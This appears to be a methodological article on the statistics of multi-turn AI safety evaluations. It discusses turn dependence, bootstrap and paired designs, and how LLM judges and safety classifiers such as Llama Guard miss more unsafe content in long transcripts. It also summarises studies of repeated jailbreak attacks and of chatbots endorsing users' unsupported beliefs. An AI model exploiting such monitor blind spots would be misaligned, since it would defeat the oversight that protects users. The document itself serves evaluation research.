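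Small studies are affected most. In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley, Dong and colleagues (2026) had three judges score 112 turns of automated attacks on three models, but the turns came from only 15 conversations. The attacks succeeded in four of the 15 (26.7%), so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 52%. They also report that models often became firmer during the attacks that failed. Selection could produce that pattern, because attacks in which the model became less firm were more likely to succeed and so be excluded from the failed group.

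### How much significance disappears

Schessl (2026), in *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, studied 202 conversations between five German-speaking users and four chatbots, with 11,639 turns (which Schessl calls turn pairs). Schessl calculated 66 measures for every turn, such as how far the wording had moved since the previous turn, and tested whether any were associated with an automated judge's labels, such as one marking a reply as manipulative. Treating every turn as independent produced 81 statistically significant associations. After correction for the dependence between turns, 47 remained, 42% fewer.

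Schessl corrected for dependence in two ways. The first uses the correlation between a measure's value at one turn and its value at the previous turn, called the lag-1 autocorrelation and written ρ:

effective number of turns = number of turns × (1 − ρ) ÷ (1 + ρ)

With a ρ of 0.8, 200 turns provide about as much information as 22 independent ones (200 × 0.2 ÷ 1.8). In Schessl's example, a weak association has a p-value of 0.034 if all 200 turns are treated as independent, but 0.51 if they are counted as 22. The p-value is the chance of seeing an association at least that strong if none exists, so the corrected result is little evidence of one.

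The second correction is a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data:

1. Draw 202 conversations at random from the original 202, allowing repeats, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Keep every turn of each conversation drawn, and recalculate the result.
3. Repeat this 2,000 times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the original one is.

Drawing single turns instead would break up the conversations and hide the dependence.

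The bootstrap is the safer choice for refusal rates. Schessl calculates ρ within each conversation, so the formula can miss lasting differences between conversations. In the example with rates of 90% and 30%, one reply does not help predict the next within a conversation, so ρ is about zero and the formula would count all 1,000 replies as independent. The bootstrap would come close to the correct 229, because it draws or omits each conversation's ten replies together.

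The 42% figure should not be applied to other studies. Conversations by the same person also resemble each other, and five people are too few to resample. In a revised abstract, Schessl counts four users, one of whom supplied 79.1% of the turns, and reports a loss of 46.2% in this dataset but only 0%, 0% and 5.3% in three public ones.

An association that loses significance after correction may also be real. Schessl set aside 50 conversations to check the findings from the other 152. Of the associations that had survived correction, 57% were significant again in the same direction, compared with 30% of those that had not. Correction therefore helped to identify the more reliable findings.

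### Does ignoring dependence always inflate significance?

Schessl describes the error as "inflation, never deflation", but the formula gives deflation when ρ is negative, which happens if high values tend to follow low ones. With a ρ of −0.4, 200 turns count as about 467. The revised abstract reports autocorrelations from −0.393 to 0.922, so some measures do have a negative ρ.

The formula is also too strict for many associations. It suits the average of one measure, such as a refusal rate over 200 turns. For the correlation between two measures, the loss depends on both autocorrelations:

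effective number of turns = number of turns × (1 − ρ₁ρ₂) ÷ (1 + ρ₁ρ₂)

If both autocorrelations are 0.8, 200 turns count as about 44, and if either is zero, all 200 count. Schessl mistakenly argues that even randomly assigned labels would produce false positives about 70% of the time with a highly autocorrelated measure. When labels are random and independent, every ordering of them is equally likely, so the ordinary test gives false positives at its usual rate of about 5%. Real labels tend to cluster, so ignoring dependence often does inflate significance, but the 42% probably includes some associations for which the formula's correction was too strong.

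The most useful exception is a comparison of two lengths within the same conversations, where dependence makes the result more precise. Suppose that researchers cut 200 histories at a short and a long length and ask one probe at each cut. The model refuses 140 times at the short length (70%) and 120 times at the long one (60%). In 40 histories it switches from refusal to compliance, and in 20 it switches the other way. The change is 10 percentage points, and its standard error is:

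√(40 + 20 − (40 − 20)² ÷ 200) ÷ 200 ≈ 3.8 points

With two separate samples of 200 histories, the standard error would be 4.7 points, and matching the panel's precision would take about 310 histories at each length. The panel is more precise because of the 140 histories in which the reply stays the same. Lasting differences between histories cancel out, as they do with conversation fixed effects. The table shows how the gain in precision depends on the number of switches when the change is held at 10 points.

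| Refusal to compliance | Compliance to refusal | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 2.1 points |
| 40 | 20 | 3.8 points |
| 56 | 36 | 4.7 points |

The last row is what researchers should expect if the replies at the two lengths were unrelated. Pairing then gains nothing.

Ignoring the pairing can hide a real change. If 36 histories switched to compliance and 20 switched the other way, the fall would be 8 points. That is 2.2 standard errors from zero in a paired analysis, which is significant by the usual standard, but only 1.7 if the two lengths are treated as separate samples. Jamil and Schmitt used a paired bootstrap for their medical scripts, which suits a design with the same conversations at every turn.

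Some of the 60 switches would also occur if researchers repeated the probe at the same length, so only the surplus in one direction is evidence that length has an effect. If researchers attach ten probes to each history, they should still resample whole histories, because all ten replies follow the same text.

### When the judge's errors change with length

Neither a bootstrap nor a paired panel corrects a judge that makes different mistakes on long transcripts. A judge detects some share of the unsafe replies and raises false alarms on some share of the safe ones. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the relationship for correct and incorrect answers. For unsafe replies, it becomes:

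observed unsafe rate = true rate × detection rate + (1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate

Suppose that 10% of replies are unsafe at every length and that the judge always detects 90% of them, but that its false-alarm rate is 2% on short transcripts and 8% on long ones:

- short: 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 10.8%
- long: 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.08 = 16.2%

The model seems to become half again as unsafe, although only the judge has changed.

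*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends reversing the equation, with error rates estimated from replies that people have labelled:

true rate = (observed rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

This works only with the right error rates. If researchers measure them on short transcripts and use them for both lengths, the correction makes the false increase slightly larger:

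| | Observed | Corrected with short-transcript error rates | Corrected with each length's own error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short transcripts | 10.8% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Long transcripts | 16.2% | 16.1% | 10.0% |

Fiedler found the same problem in comparisons between models. On a set of biology questions, a correction that used the same error rates for both models ranked them in the wrong order, with apparent confidence.

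Judges can also miss more unsafe content as transcripts get longer, which would hide a decline in safety. In *LongGuard*, Chen and colleagues tested Llama Guard 4, the classifier that Salmani and Lewis used to score their 51-turn conversations. It caught 55.5% of unsafe passages in texts of about 250 words, 25.1% at 1,000 words and 9.1% at 4,000. Its false-alarm rate also fell, from 7.4% to 1.0%. If half the texts at each length were unsafe, the classifier would flag 31% of all texts at 250 words, 14% at 1,000 and 5% at 4,000.

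Those results suggest that the true decline in Salmani and Lewis's study could be steeper than reported, if the classifier was given whole conversations. However, Chen and colleagues surrounded the unsafe passages with harmless encyclopedia text, while Salmani and Lewis's conversations were full of attempts to obtain harmful answers. Salmani and Lewis acknowledge that such a context may influence the judge. They mention comparing scores based on the full context with scores based on single turns, but give no figures. False alarms are unlikely to explain the whole decline, because if the models had stayed completely safe, the classifier would have had to flag at least 56% of safe replies at turn 51.

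Other judges' errors are mostly false alarms. *Remembering More, Risking More* compared its judge with a human annotator, separately for replies with and without stored memory. Among 855 replies with memory, the judge flagged 112 safe replies as unsafe and missed two unsafe ones, so the published violation rates are upper bounds. Checking the judge only on replies without memory would not have revealed its error rate on replies with memory.

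Even at a steady false-alarm rate, false alarms accumulate over a conversation, as in the ten-turn attacks discussed earlier. *Beyond Unsafe Detection* (2026) tested a tool that identifies which user messages led to an unsafe reply. The tool wrongly flagged 731 of 3,683 harmless messages, or 19.8%. If such errors were independent, 67% of harmless five-turn conversations would contain at least one. False alarms also accumulate over repeated attempts. Using 6,642 human labels, *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judge errors account for much of the apparent success of attacks that generate many replies and keep the one that looks most harmful.

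Longer transcripts don't always make judging harder. In *ObjexMT* (2025), all six judge models were better at identifying an attacker's goal in longer transcripts than in shorter ones. The transcripts came from three datasets of very different difficulty, though, so the longer ones may simply have been easier.

### How to check the judge

Researchers can hide the turn number from the judge by removing turn labels and dates and sending replies from different turns in random order. The judge may still infer the position from the text, for example if a reply refers to something the user mentioned "earlier".

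A small experiment shows how to test for such clues. In *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues studied whether chatbots endorse a user's unsupported beliefs over 12 turns. They simulated nine users, each of whom had one conversation under each of three policies: periodic reminders to stay grounded in fact, a single safety instruction, or no intervention. The team removed the system messages and the intervention text before two OpenAI models scored the 27 conversations.

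On a scale from −1 to 4, conversations with periodic reminders scored 0.55 points lower for endorsement than those with no intervention (95% interval 0.32 to 0.73). If the reminders made no difference, each of the nine users' scores would be equally likely to go up or down, which gives 2⁹ = 512 equally likely patterns. The p-value of 0.0078 means that only four of these patterns would be at least as extreme as the actual result.

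Liu and colleagues then had a program predict the policy from the masked text. It was right 55.6% of the time, compared with 33.3% by chance, so the replies still contained clues and the judges were not fully blind. Researchers can run the same check for conversation length by having a program predict the turn number from each reply. If the program beats chance, the judge could in principle infer the turn number too, though that doesn't prove that the judge's verdicts depend on it.

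The pilot supports only a modest conclusion because its users were simulated, its judges were automated, and its independent units are the nine users, not the 324 turns. Each conversation received a single score, so the results can't show when the endorsement began. Periodic reminders did about as well as the single instruction (a difference of −0.03 points), so the study gives no evidence that repeating the reminder helps.

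A second check is to score each reply twice, once with its history and once without. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) tested five safety classifiers and found that adding one harmless, irrelevant document changed some of their verdicts. If the two scores differ mainly at late turns, the judge may be reacting to the history. It may be right to do so when the history changes what a request means, so people need to read a sample of the disagreements. The judge's instructions should also specify what it may take into account. In *DailySafe* (2026), a test of safety in everyday conversations with images, the judge considers only what the model could have known at the time, and a later correction does not cancel earlier unsafe advice.

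Researchers can also plant the same unsafe turn at different positions. *LALM-as-a-Judge* (Ivry and Watanabe, 2026) took 100 safe spoken dialogues of three to ten turns and replaced one turn at a time with an unsafe version, producing 24,000 variants. Because researchers know which turn is unsafe, any difference in detection between positions comes from the judge or from how the turn fits its surroundings.

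Human labels at each length are the most direct check on the judge, and they should cover replies it called safe as well as those it called unsafe. *A Coin Flip for Safety* covers only replies that one judge had flagged, so it can't show how many harmful replies that judge missed. The number of labels matters too. With 100 truly safe replies at each length, the difference between false-alarm rates of 2% and 8% would have a standard error of about 3 points, so the sample would be barely large enough to detect it. With 300 at each length, the standard error would fall to 1.8 points.

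The people who label the replies should not see the judge's verdicts. In the pilot for *Enjoy Your Talk*, the judge seemed to grow more lenient over a conversation. The five annotators could see its scores, which may have pulled their own ratings toward the judge's. The 59 turns they rated also came from only ten dialogues. Even careful annotators make mistakes. Ivry and Watanabe's raters, who did not know which turn was unsafe, recognized 97% of the unsafe dialogues but also marked about 15% of the safe ones as unsafe.

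The final margin of error should include uncertainty about the judge's error rates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of scientific peer review, did this with 10,000 bootstrap rounds. In each round, it resampled whole papers, drew new values for the judge's error rates and recalculated the corrected result. It assumed the error rates were constant across all the data. For a study of conversation length, researchers would instead draw a separate pair of error rates for each length.

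### What to report with a curve

The table uses an invented claim that a model's refusal rate for harmful requests falls from 80% at turn 1 to 60% at turn 20. Each row gives something the study should report, one possible answer, and how that answer would change the interpretation of the claim. Length equalization means cutting all conversations to the same number of turns, as Ozmen and Majumdar did.

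| What to report | A possible answer | How the reading would change |
|---|---|---|
| Number at risk at each turn | 50 of 1,000 conversations reach turn 20, and the model refused 62% of those 50 at turn 1 | Selection probably explains most of the fall |
| Stopping rule | Every attack ends at its first success | Constant differences between requests can't explain the fall, so the model, the attacker or the requests must have changed |
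| Tries allowed | One try at turn 1 and two at turn 20, where either answer counts as compliance | An unchanged model's rate could fall as low as 64% |
| Token counts | 100,000 tokens at turn 20, and neutral text of the same length also gives 60% | The fall does not depend on what the user said |
| Missing runs | 250 of 1,000 runs at turn 20 return nothing and count as compliance | The model refused 600 of 750 usable requests, which is still 80% |
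| Item screening | The study chose requests by their refusals at turn 1, and new replies at turn 1 give 65% | Most of the fall is regression to the mean |
| Results with and without length equalization | The same conversations, cut at both turns, also go from 80% to 60% | A change in the mix of conversations can't explain the fall |
| Judge errors at each length | The judge recognizes every refusal at turn 1 but only three-quarters at turn 20 | The true rate is still 80% |

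Studies need to report missing results even when they handle them with a fixed rule. *DailySafe* always divides by all 195 of its cases and never counts a missing judgment as a success. This prevents a model from raising its score by failing to respond, but if judgments go missing more often in long conversations, the rule would lower the success rate there even if the model's behavior stayed the same.

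Even without selection, a small number at risk makes the curve imprecise. With 1,000 conversations at turn 1 and 50 at turn 20, the 95% interval for the 20-point fall runs from about 6 to 34 points.
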